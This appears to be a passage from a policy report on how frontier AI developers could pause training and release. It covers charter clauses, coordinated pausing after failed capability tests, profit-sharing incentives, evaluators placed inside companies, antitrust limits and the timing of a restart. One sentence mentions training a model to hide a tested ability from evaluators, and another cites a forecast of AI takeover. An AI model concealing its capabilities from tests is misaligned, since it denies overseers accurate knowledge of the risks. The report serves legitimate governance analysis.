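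In June 2026 Anthropic made a broader offer in an essay, writing that if others at the frontier stopped in a way it could verify, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). This was a forecast, not quite a promise. Anthropic said a real pause would need companies in several countries, notably the United States and China, to stop together under rules everyone could check, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). No company publicly accepted. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should settle such rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

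### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would agree the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

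The promise would help the leader more than it would help OpenAI. A leader about to reach a dangerous capability could slow down without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it, though other competitors still might. It might also gain OpenAI's staff and computers for safety work. But the leader would have no duty to slow down, so OpenAI's help could speed up the final stage of development instead of making it safer.

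OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. No other frontier company has adopted such a clause, and there is no public record of OpenAI invoking it. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, and it would have to decide this when its investors stood to lose the most. Anthropic would be the obvious candidate, but its founders left OpenAI over safety, and each company could easily argue that the other does not qualify. By 2026 both were also selling to the same customers, and OpenAI had no plan for compensating its shareholders if it stopped.

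A workable version would replace "values" with facts an outsider could check, such as a passed audit, and would name the person who decides. It would also state what the assisting company receives in return. OpenAI left these terms for later, when the two sides would have had the least time to negotiate.

### Pausing after a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023, ties a joint pause to test results. The scheme has five steps:

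1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and find ways to reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds fixed in advance.

The third step makes reporting a failure much less damaging to a company, because its rivals stop too. If it paused alone, it would lose its lead for having looked carefully enough to find a problem.

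Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, and all pause if one company's model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

No group of frontier companies has adopted the second or third version. Pressure alone has a poor record. Felstead recalls that the open letter of March 2023, which Musk signed, attracted tens of thousands of signatures but led nobody to pause.

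The scheme needs tests that give clear answers, but Anthropic's experience suggests that tests often will not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the results did not prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. In a joint scheme, companies would have to decide on similarly unclear evidence whether to halt billions of dollars' worth of work at a competitor.

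Companies would also argue over which models count as similar. A company that is behind might welcome the leader's failure and try to prolong the investigation. One that is ahead might choose easier tests, or train a model to hide the ability being tested. An independent auditor with the power to set the tests would reduce these problems, but a company outside the scheme could still continue development.

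### A share in the rival's profits

In July, Axios described the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. One way to escape this dilemma is to give each company a share in the other's success.

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to pause for six months. The table shows each company's profits over the following two years, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of accidents. The figures are invented.

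| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 11 |
| **A continues** | A earns 11, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B pauses, A earns 11 by continuing and 8 by pausing. If B continues, A earns 6 by continuing and 2 by pausing. So A continues either way. B reasons the same way, so each earns 6, although each would have earned 8 if both had paused.

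Now suppose each company gives the other a fraction *s* of its profits. If B pauses and A continues, A's shareholders receive (1 − *s*) × 11 + *s* × 2, which equals 11 − 9*s*. If both pause, they still receive 8, so pausing is better once *s* is above one third. If B continues, A's shareholders receive 2 + 9*s* by pausing and 6 by continuing, so pausing is better once *s* is above four ninths, or about 44%.

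| Share each company gives the other | A's gain from pausing if B pauses | A's gain from pausing if B continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$3.0 billion | −$4.0 billion |
| 20% | −$1.2 billion | −$2.2 billion |
| 40% | +$0.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 50% | +$1.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |

With shares of 40%, each company pauses only if it expects the other to, so mistrust could still lead both to race. With shares of 50%, each pauses whatever the other does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found a similar effect in a mathematical model of teams that give up safety to win a race to build AI. The teams take fewer risks when they mind less about another team winning, and a share of the winner's profits would make them mind less.

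The closest real case is Google, which owns 13.4% of Anthropic while competing with it. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google. In the example, if A owned 13.4% of B and B owned none of A, A would receive about $9.1 billion by pausing alongside B and $11.3 billion by continuing. A would have to own more than half of B to make more money by pausing. B's decision would not change, because its other shareholders keep the same fraction of its profits whether or not it pauses. Google's stake therefore slightly reduces the cost of a pause at Google, but not at Anthropic.

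The swap would require very large shareholdings. At the 3 December price, 40% of Anthropic was worth roughly $870 billion. Regulators would almost certainly challenge a swap of that size between leading competitors. They would have good reason to, because a company that owns much of its rival also gains less from cutting prices or improving its products. The founders also have motives for racing besides money.

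Rivals could sign a temporary contract to pay a pausing company part of the revenue they gain from its customers during the pause. The payments would offset some of its lost sales, though the companies would argue over which customers had moved because of the pause. No frontier company has announced such a contract. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits. That would make winning the race less valuable, but it would not give a company income during a pause.

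### Money set aside for a pause

A reserve fund would revive the purpose of Anthropic's 2023 finances clause in a form harder to abandon. The company would put cash into a separate trust, which could release it only during a declared pause, to pay for computing contracts and staff. US nuclear operators similarly set money aside, often in an outside trust, to dismantle their reactors.

The earlier estimates for Anthropic suggest how large such a fund might need to be. If its revenue halved, a six-month pause would use about $28 billion, or 12% of its cash. Anthropic could cover that without a fund, so a fund would matter more at a company with less money, which might otherwise spend its last spare cash on more computers. No frontier company has announced such a fund.

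A fund makes a pause affordable, but it does not make managers want one. A deposit that the company forfeits if it breaks its promise to pause would give them a reason to keep it. In the two-company example, A gains $3 billion by continuing instead of pausing if B pauses, and $4 billion if B continues. A $5 billion deposit would exceed either gain, so A would be better off pausing whatever B does.

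Getting A to sign is difficult because if it makes the deposit alone, B continues, and A ends up with $2 billion instead of $6 billion. A would sign only if B did the same, and antitrust lawyers could then attack the agreement between them. A company might still accept a smaller deposit to reassure staff or a regulator. The money should go to someone with no interest in the outcome, because a recipient who profits from the forfeit has a reason to declare the promise broken.

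Pause commitments are also weak when the company itself judges whether the conditions have been met. A company that has promised to pause "if a model is dangerous" can keep its deposit by calling the model safe, and one that will receive money during a pause may claim that any late product was delayed for safety. An outside body therefore has to decide when a pause begins and ends.

### Clauses with customers and suppliers

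Anthropic's 2023 policy required its contracts with companies that distribute its models to include the same or similar safety measures. Under the current policy, a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. These rules keep distributors from undermining the safeguards, but they do not cover the cost of a pause.

A customer contract could excuse the company from delivering a new model on time during a declared safety pause, so that customers could not claim damages. In exchange, the company could guarantee the present model and its price for, say, a year, which would give customers a reason to stay. There is no public evidence that any frontier company's standard contracts contain both clauses. The clauses would fail if a rival's model became so much better that customers preferred to pay for that model as well.

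The supplier terms suggested earlier would reduce the computing bill. But terms that apply only during a safety pause won't work unless the supplier accepts the company's word that the pause is for safety, or both sides accept an auditor's judgment.

A clause that *forces* a company to pause is harder to write, because it works only if the other side wants to enforce it. A contract could let customers cancel without a fee if the company releases a model that has failed a safety test, but many would want the new model and ignore the breach. Computing suppliers earn less during a pause, so they have no reason to insist on one either. An insurer is a better counterparty because it would have to pay for an accident. It could refuse cover for any model the company trained in breach of its own conditions.

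### Evaluators inside the company

Nearly all of these devices need someone who can tell whether a company has stopped. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of evaluators from an outside body, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

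Amodei writes that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals and had begun working with them by 30 November. Embedded evaluators let a rival see that the pause is real, which makes promises to match it more believable. They can also reassure staff and investors that management is using the time as it said it would. They do not reduce any of the losses a company takes by pausing alone.

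To verify a pause in pretraining, evaluators would need a list of all the company's computers, including rented ones. They could compare that list with the computing bills and read the logs of what each machine was doing. Then they would interview the people who normally run training. A single large run is difficult to hide from someone with that access.

Slower ways of improving models are easier to disguise during a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the summer of 2026, warns that a company might generate training data for later use, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Much safety research also makes models more capable. The paper suggests requiring companies to publish most of the code and results from the computing they use for safety research, so that any advance would help competitors as much as themselves.

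Embedded evaluators lack bank supervisors' legal authority and power to impose penalties. A company that invited evaluators in can narrow their access or ask them to leave, and this dependence on the company's goodwill may make them reluctant to report bad news. Anthropic reduced a related conflict in April 2026 by giving its trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. An evaluator's contract could go further by requiring public notice whenever the company restricts access.

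### The antitrust obstacle

Companies face greater legal risk the more firmly they agree to pause together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, covers agreements between competitors. Courts judge most of these agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into that group, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

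An agreement between competitors to pause may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and cases brought by state prosecutors, which federal officials cannot stop.

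The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is designed. A company that pauses alone is safe because it has no agreement with rivals. A formal joint pause is the most exposed. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test still stops another company's product. Firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties make a pause more credible, but they also make it easier to challenge in court because they help prove that an agreement exists.

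Conditional promises also carry some antitrust risk. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that publicly invited a competitor to raise prices, even when the competitor did not accept. An offer to pause if others do has a very different purpose, but a cautious lawyer would notice the resemblance. A company is safer publishing its own conditions for stopping and letting rivals decide for themselves.

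Fear of a lawsuit may do more harm than the law itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) raises the concern that companies will avoid even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

### What government could do

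The smallest step would be for federal antitrust agencies to issue guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants the resulting guidance to explain when a safety pause would get a balanced assessment instead of automatic condemnation. This would reassure companies, but it would not bind courts, state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

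A law that required all frontier developers to stop at a given danger threshold would largely remove the problem, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. It would also protect a careful company's lead, at least against domestic rivals. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Amodei's proposed waiting period is a milder form of the same idea. It would keep a new model out of capabilities research for an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Because sales could continue, the rule would cost companies little revenue. It would apply to every company, unlike Anthropic's current 14-day experiment, which binds only Anthropic. Lifland estimates that the longer rule, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can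 do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are highly uncertain.

The AI Futures Project suggests stricter rules. One would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. Another would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The second rule would keep the computers earning money, although demand might not grow fast enough to fill them. Inspectors could more easily measure how a company divides its computing than decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

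The main objection to any national rule is still that it would not bind foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker US models to imitate and fewer methods to steal. That effect would shrink as Chinese companies made more advances of their own. The project wants national rules to lead to an international agreement as early as possible.

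The government has so far chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

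By these accounts, the companies agreed on how to check their work but not on how fast to do it. The accord is voluntary, so it probably gives them no antitrust protection for a joint pause, but it could supply some of the verification a pause needs. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards require auditors to confirm publicly which training runs have stopped, each company will have better evidence for deciding whether to match a rival's pause.

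## Setting the length of a pause and ending it

A company ends a pause because it has done what it paused to do or because it can no longer sustain it. Five things can force an early end: falling too far behind rivals, running short of cash, losing key staff, losing investors it still needs, and losing the board's support. Whichever would happen first sets the maximum length of the pause.

Estimating these limits separately overstates how long a pause can last, because reaching one brings the others closer. If a pause cuts a listed company's share price by 30%, 200 key researchers who each hold $10 million of unvested shares lose a total of $600 million. Unless the company makes up the loss, some of them leave, and those who stay need longer to restart training. Each month of delay puts the company another month behind its competitors, which slows its sales and gives shareholders another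 reason to sell. If safety researchers leave, the pause itself also lasts longer.

A listed company with plenty of cash can go through much of this before it has trouble paying its bills. If a private company is about to raise money, a lower valuation makes that harder and reduces the value of its staff's shares at the same time.

### The measured gaps between models

The leading US companies' public models have similar capabilities. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the models' scores in *The Epoch Brief* on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1.

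Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, so Anthropic's five-point lead in public models lasted about a week. Google took longer to catch up with Fable 5.1, releasing Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, six weeks after Fable 5.1 went on sale. Anthropic's training delay is at least that long.

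A single score hides some differences between models. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, although the two had the same score in October. The leader also varies by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Anthropic earns much of its revenue from programmers, so its position in software matters more to its sales than its overall rank does.

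Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's gap from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

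Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI, and calculates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which suggests how long a company can keep a dangerous hacking ability scarce by holding back a release. GLM-5.3, the top open model in that ranking, has already built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser in Epoch AI's tests, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

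All these figures describe publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants the two companies to make theirs public. If Anthropic is holding back a much stronger model and OpenAI is not, Anthropic's real lead is larger than its public one. If both are holding models back, outsiders cannot tell who is ahead. A release hold can also make a company appear to be falling behind while its research keeps up.

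A company planning a pause therefore needs to estimate two gaps between its models and its competitors' models. The gap between public models affects its sales, and anyone can measure it. The gap between internal models affects which company first builds something dangerous, but the company knows only how capable its own internal models are.

### How far behind a pause puts the company

A company that is level with its main rival has no lead to use up, so it has to decide how far behind it is willing to fall. If rivals keep their usual pace:

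longest pause = (lead at the start + largest gap the company will accept) ÷ share of its normal progress that the pause stops

The next table assumes that the company will accept falling three months behind. That figure is loosely based on how quickly OpenAI's sales recovered in 2026.

| Share of progress stopped | Longest pause if level with the rival | Longest pause if two months ahead |
|---|---|---|
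| 50% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 75% | 4 months | Almost 7 months |
| 100% | 3 months | 5 months |

The share of progress that a pause stops is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It is 100% if all capabilities research stops, and lower if only pretraining is paused. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to recover some, but far from all, of Anthropic's six weeks, which suggests a share well above half. The share probably rises as a pause goes on, because researchers run out of questions that small experiments can answer.

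### What a short delay buys

The AI Futures Project puts the share far lower. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use methods developed in December. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this build-up of methods an "algorithmic overhang" and, partly for that reason, prefers delaying the use of new models to delaying their training.

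Two to three days is about 6% of six weeks. If Anthropic also falls behind its rivals by only two to three days, the delay hurts it much less than Amodei's description of it as "very substantial" suggests. Critics who say the delay achieves almost nothing would then have to accept that Anthropic loses almost none of its lead, although its next model could still reach customers six weeks late.

Waiting periods cause a longer delay because they apply to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a period would delay superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

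| Measure | Estimate by | What it delays | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
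| 60-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The AI Futures Project's model simulates how fast AI improves as computing power grows and AI does more of the research. Forecasters estimate the effect of a waiting period by running the simulation with and without it and comparing when AI reaches each milestone. Lifland's figures are medians from a wide range of possible results.

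The delay from one wait is shorter than the wait itself because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Suppose they work at twice their unaided speed with the old model and two and a half times with the new one. The time lost is:

delay = wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

During a 14-day wait, the company would lose 14 × (1 − 2 ÷ 2.5), or 2.8 days. It would lose the full 14 only if all research stopped.

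These small losses add up over many models. If each improvement is small, the total is roughly:

total delay = wait × ln(final research speed ÷ starting research speed)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is 1 for a 2.7-fold increase in speed and 2 for a 7.4-fold increase. In this simplified version, Lifland's delays of two and four weeks correspond to those two increases, and Gould and Bostock's 37 days to a 14-fold increase. That probably explains most of the difference between their figures, since superintelligence comes after the automation of white-collar work and more improvements are delayed along the way. The formula overstates the effect of long waits, giving 159 days for a 60-day wait, against 126 in the simulation.

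Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, used a simpler calculation in which a 14-day wait for each of six more generations of Claude adds up to 84 days. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's result because Häggström deliberately and generously assumes that nobody makes any progress during the waits.

The timing of the milestones is uncertain by far more than any of these delays. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI is slower to learn to judge whether a research result will be useful in practice. That one change moves the projected automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. Slower progress would probably also make a waiting period less effective, since the AI Futures Project expects restrictions on research models to have larger effects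 when AI improves quickly.

The estimates also apply only to companies that follow the rule. If Anthropic waits alone, a rival can still reach the same milestones on its own schedule.

A pause also gives staff time for safety work, a benefit that does not depend on delaying anyone's capabilities. If 100 transferred engineers spend all six weeks on security and alignment, they do more than 11 person-years of work before the run begins. This work is most valuable when it has to be done before the run. Protection against theft is one example, because a company cannot take back weights that someone has already copied.

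The AI Futures Project argues that time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A company that can pause for only a few months in total might therefore save most of them for later. But the group makes an exception where protection against theft is weak.

### Pauses of six weeks, six months and eighteen months

This example uses a hypothetical company with Anthropic's finances that is level with its main rival and willing to fall three months behind. From December 2026 it stops pretraining and holds back new frontier models, but continues smaller research. The example assumes that the pause stops 75% of the company's normal progress. The cash figures use the worst case from the runway estimates, in which revenue halves on the first day.

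| Length of pause | Progress lost | Cash used | First limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | About 1 month | $6 billion | None |
| Six months | 4.5 months | $28 billion | The accepted gap, after about 4 months |
| Eighteen months | 13.5 months | About $114 billion | The accepted gap, after about 4 months |

A six-week pause keeps the company well within every limit. Few researchers would leave over so short a wait, and nothing in Anthropic's share price suggests that investors would force a restart. This depends mainly on the pause ending on time. If management keeps extending it by another six weeks, staff and customers will start to treat it as open-ended. A company with only a few months of cash could fail even with a six-week pause if it lost a funding round.

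In the six-month case, the company reaches its accepted gap about two months before the planned end. It could complete the pause if it began six weeks ahead, if the pause stopped only half of its progress, or if its main rival slowed down to match. The company has enough cash, and the retention award described earlier would last the full six months, though a few star employees might leave anyway.

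The release hold adds to the pressure in this case. Raschka found that flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. If that pattern holds, customers will be able to download a model as good as Fable 5.2 sometime between January and May 2027. A company still selling only Fable 5.2 would then have to cut its price or rely on the quality of its service. Releasing new versions of existing models would help, if the reason for the pause allowed it.

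An eighteen-month pause is possible only if the company accepts falling more than a year behind. The next limit would probably be keeping key staff, perhaps in the second six months, though this timing is a guess because no frontier company has tried such a pause. The cash would last, since the company would use about $114 billion of its $240 billion, including the higher computing payments that begin in October 2027. It could spend up to about $55 billion more if the payment schedule omits the SpaceXAI rent and the company keeps that capacity.

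Founders with a voting majority could resist outside shareholders for all eighteen months, but the directors might stop supporting them sooner. The directors would have to decide whether a company so far behind could still serve its public purpose. Their answer would depend on whether they thought the danger had passed and on what rivals and governments had done during the pause.

The company sets the accepted gap itself, unlike the other limits. It has to stop paying people when it runs out of cash, but if it falls three months behind, it can choose to fall further. People disagree more broadly about whether it should.

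### The dispute over longer unilateral pauses

Amodei favours slowing down but opposes a general pause, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He also argues that Anthropic can pull other companies toward safer practices, and that it has more influence when it leads. A long pause would give up some of that influence. Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place would keep part of its influence.

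In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses that admission against the argument for leading. He doubts that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence in exchange for safety practices that are not good enough.

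The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. The group therefore wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refuses, the group would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. This is a plan for governments as much as companies, and a single company's pause could at most start it.

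Häggström thinks a company should stop regardless of what its rivals do. He compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, "and do so unconditionally". Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström says Mowshowitz also defended it against the writer Scott Alexander, who had published an essay called *Against SURA*.

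According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months.

The measured gaps weaken the argument that the leading company can gain much time by stopping alone. If it stops for good and its rivals carry on, they reach the next capabilities later than it would have, by about the length of its lead plus whatever time they would have saved by copying it. Judging by public models, the lead between Anthropic and OpenAI was about a week in November, though it would be longer if the leader had a much stronger hidden model. Even a lead of several months would give far less time than the AI Futures Project says is needed, or than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

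The case for a long unilateral pause therefore rests mostly on how others would respond. Williams and Freund suggest that governments might treat such a pause as a credible warning. Rivals might slow down, or they might hire the company's staff and take its customers. The pauses of 2026 are too short to show which is more likely. Häggström argues on moral grounds that the company should stop contributing to the danger even if others continue, so that argument does not depend on how rivals respond.

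Amodei's reasons are strongest against a long pause by one company alone. They are much weaker against a pause of a few months, which would not give the lead to an authoritarian state if US companies at the frontier are level with one another. Amodei accepts this by delaying training for six weeks.

### Setting the purpose and the restart conditions

Before pausing, the company should write down what it wants to achieve in a form that someone else can check. "Let safety catch up" is too vague. "Make it impractical for an outside attacker or a single employee to copy the weights" leads directly to conditions such as these:

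- An outside team spends four weeks trying to steal a decoy file of the same size as the weights, and fails.
- No one person can move the weights or approve access to them alone.
- Monitoring covers every machine that will take part in the run, including rented ones.

Conditions for alignment are harder to write, because tests of a model's behaviour often give unclear results. One solution is to add a minimum testing period, so that a quick pass is not enough. annawang suggests starting at 10 days and possibly extending to 90 for later models, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, long tasks or memory, take time to appear. The period also needs conditions, because otherwise the company could spend it doing very little.

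The company should also decide in advance what counts as an emergency. In annawang's proposal, an outside auditor can let a company use one named version of a model early, but only to respond to a specific incident. During a pause, a similar exception might cover a repaired model that can stop an ongoing attack.

### Reviews and warning signs

Reviews should come before dates when waiting becomes more expensive. Anthropic, for instance, can first give notice on its SpaceXAI capacity in January 2027, and would want to know before then whether it still needs that capacity. Reviews would also be useful just before a retention award pays out, or before a large group of shareholders becomes free to sell.

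Between reviews, someone should track each limit against a threshold the company chose before the pause began. The thresholds below are examples that a company would need to adapt to its own position.

| Limit | What to watch | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Rivals' public models, compared with the company's own unreleased ones | A rival sells a model that the company would need more than three months to match |
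| Cash | Runway from the actual contracts, with revenue held at its present level | Less than 24 months |
| Staff | Resignations and refused job offers among key researchers, including safety staff | Twice the usual rate for two months |
| Investors | Share price compared with other AI companies, or the terms offered for new money | A fall 30% larger than the sector's |
| Board | Votes on continuing the pause, and empty seats | A majority of only one |

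When a threshold is crossed, the company should hold its next review sooner rather than restart training automatically. If the restart were automatic, a rival could end the pause by releasing a model early. The company should also track the safety work. If two reviews pass without progress on a condition, more waiting probably won't help, and the company needs a different plan or more people working on the problem.

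### Extending, ending and restarting

If the company has met its conditions at a review, it can restart. If it has not, and no limit is close, it should extend the pause and announce the date of the next decision.

The decision is hard when a company is close to a limit but has not met its conditions. It can narrow the pause before ending it, for example by releasing a model whose safeguards are ready while still holding back the large training run. Patel would go further and require every new model to be on public sale for at least 90 days before a company may use it to build the next one. That would bring in revenue while research waits, but it is unsuitable for a model that is dangerous in customers' hands. The company can also ask its rivals to match the pause, or seek government help. If it still decides to restart, it should say publicly which conditions it has not met, because loosening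 them quietly would make its next pause much less credible.

Restarting is also risky, because staff have weeks of postponed experiments waiting, computers become available all at once, and managers want to make up lost time. The first large run also combines every improvement that researchers found during the pause, so the resulting model may be more capable than anyone expected. The AI Futures Project thinks companies may need an explicit plan for that outcome.

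The company can reduce the danger by restarting in stages. It could begin with a smaller run that uses the new methods and compare the resulting model's abilities with the forecast before using the full cluster. During the large run, it could stop at fixed points to test saved versions, and one named person could halt training if a version exceeds the forecast by an agreed margin. Engineers who moved to security should stay there until the new controls have worked through at least one complete run. Any bonus for finishing the delayed model quickly should also wait until then, since it would give people a reason to skip the checks the company paused to build.
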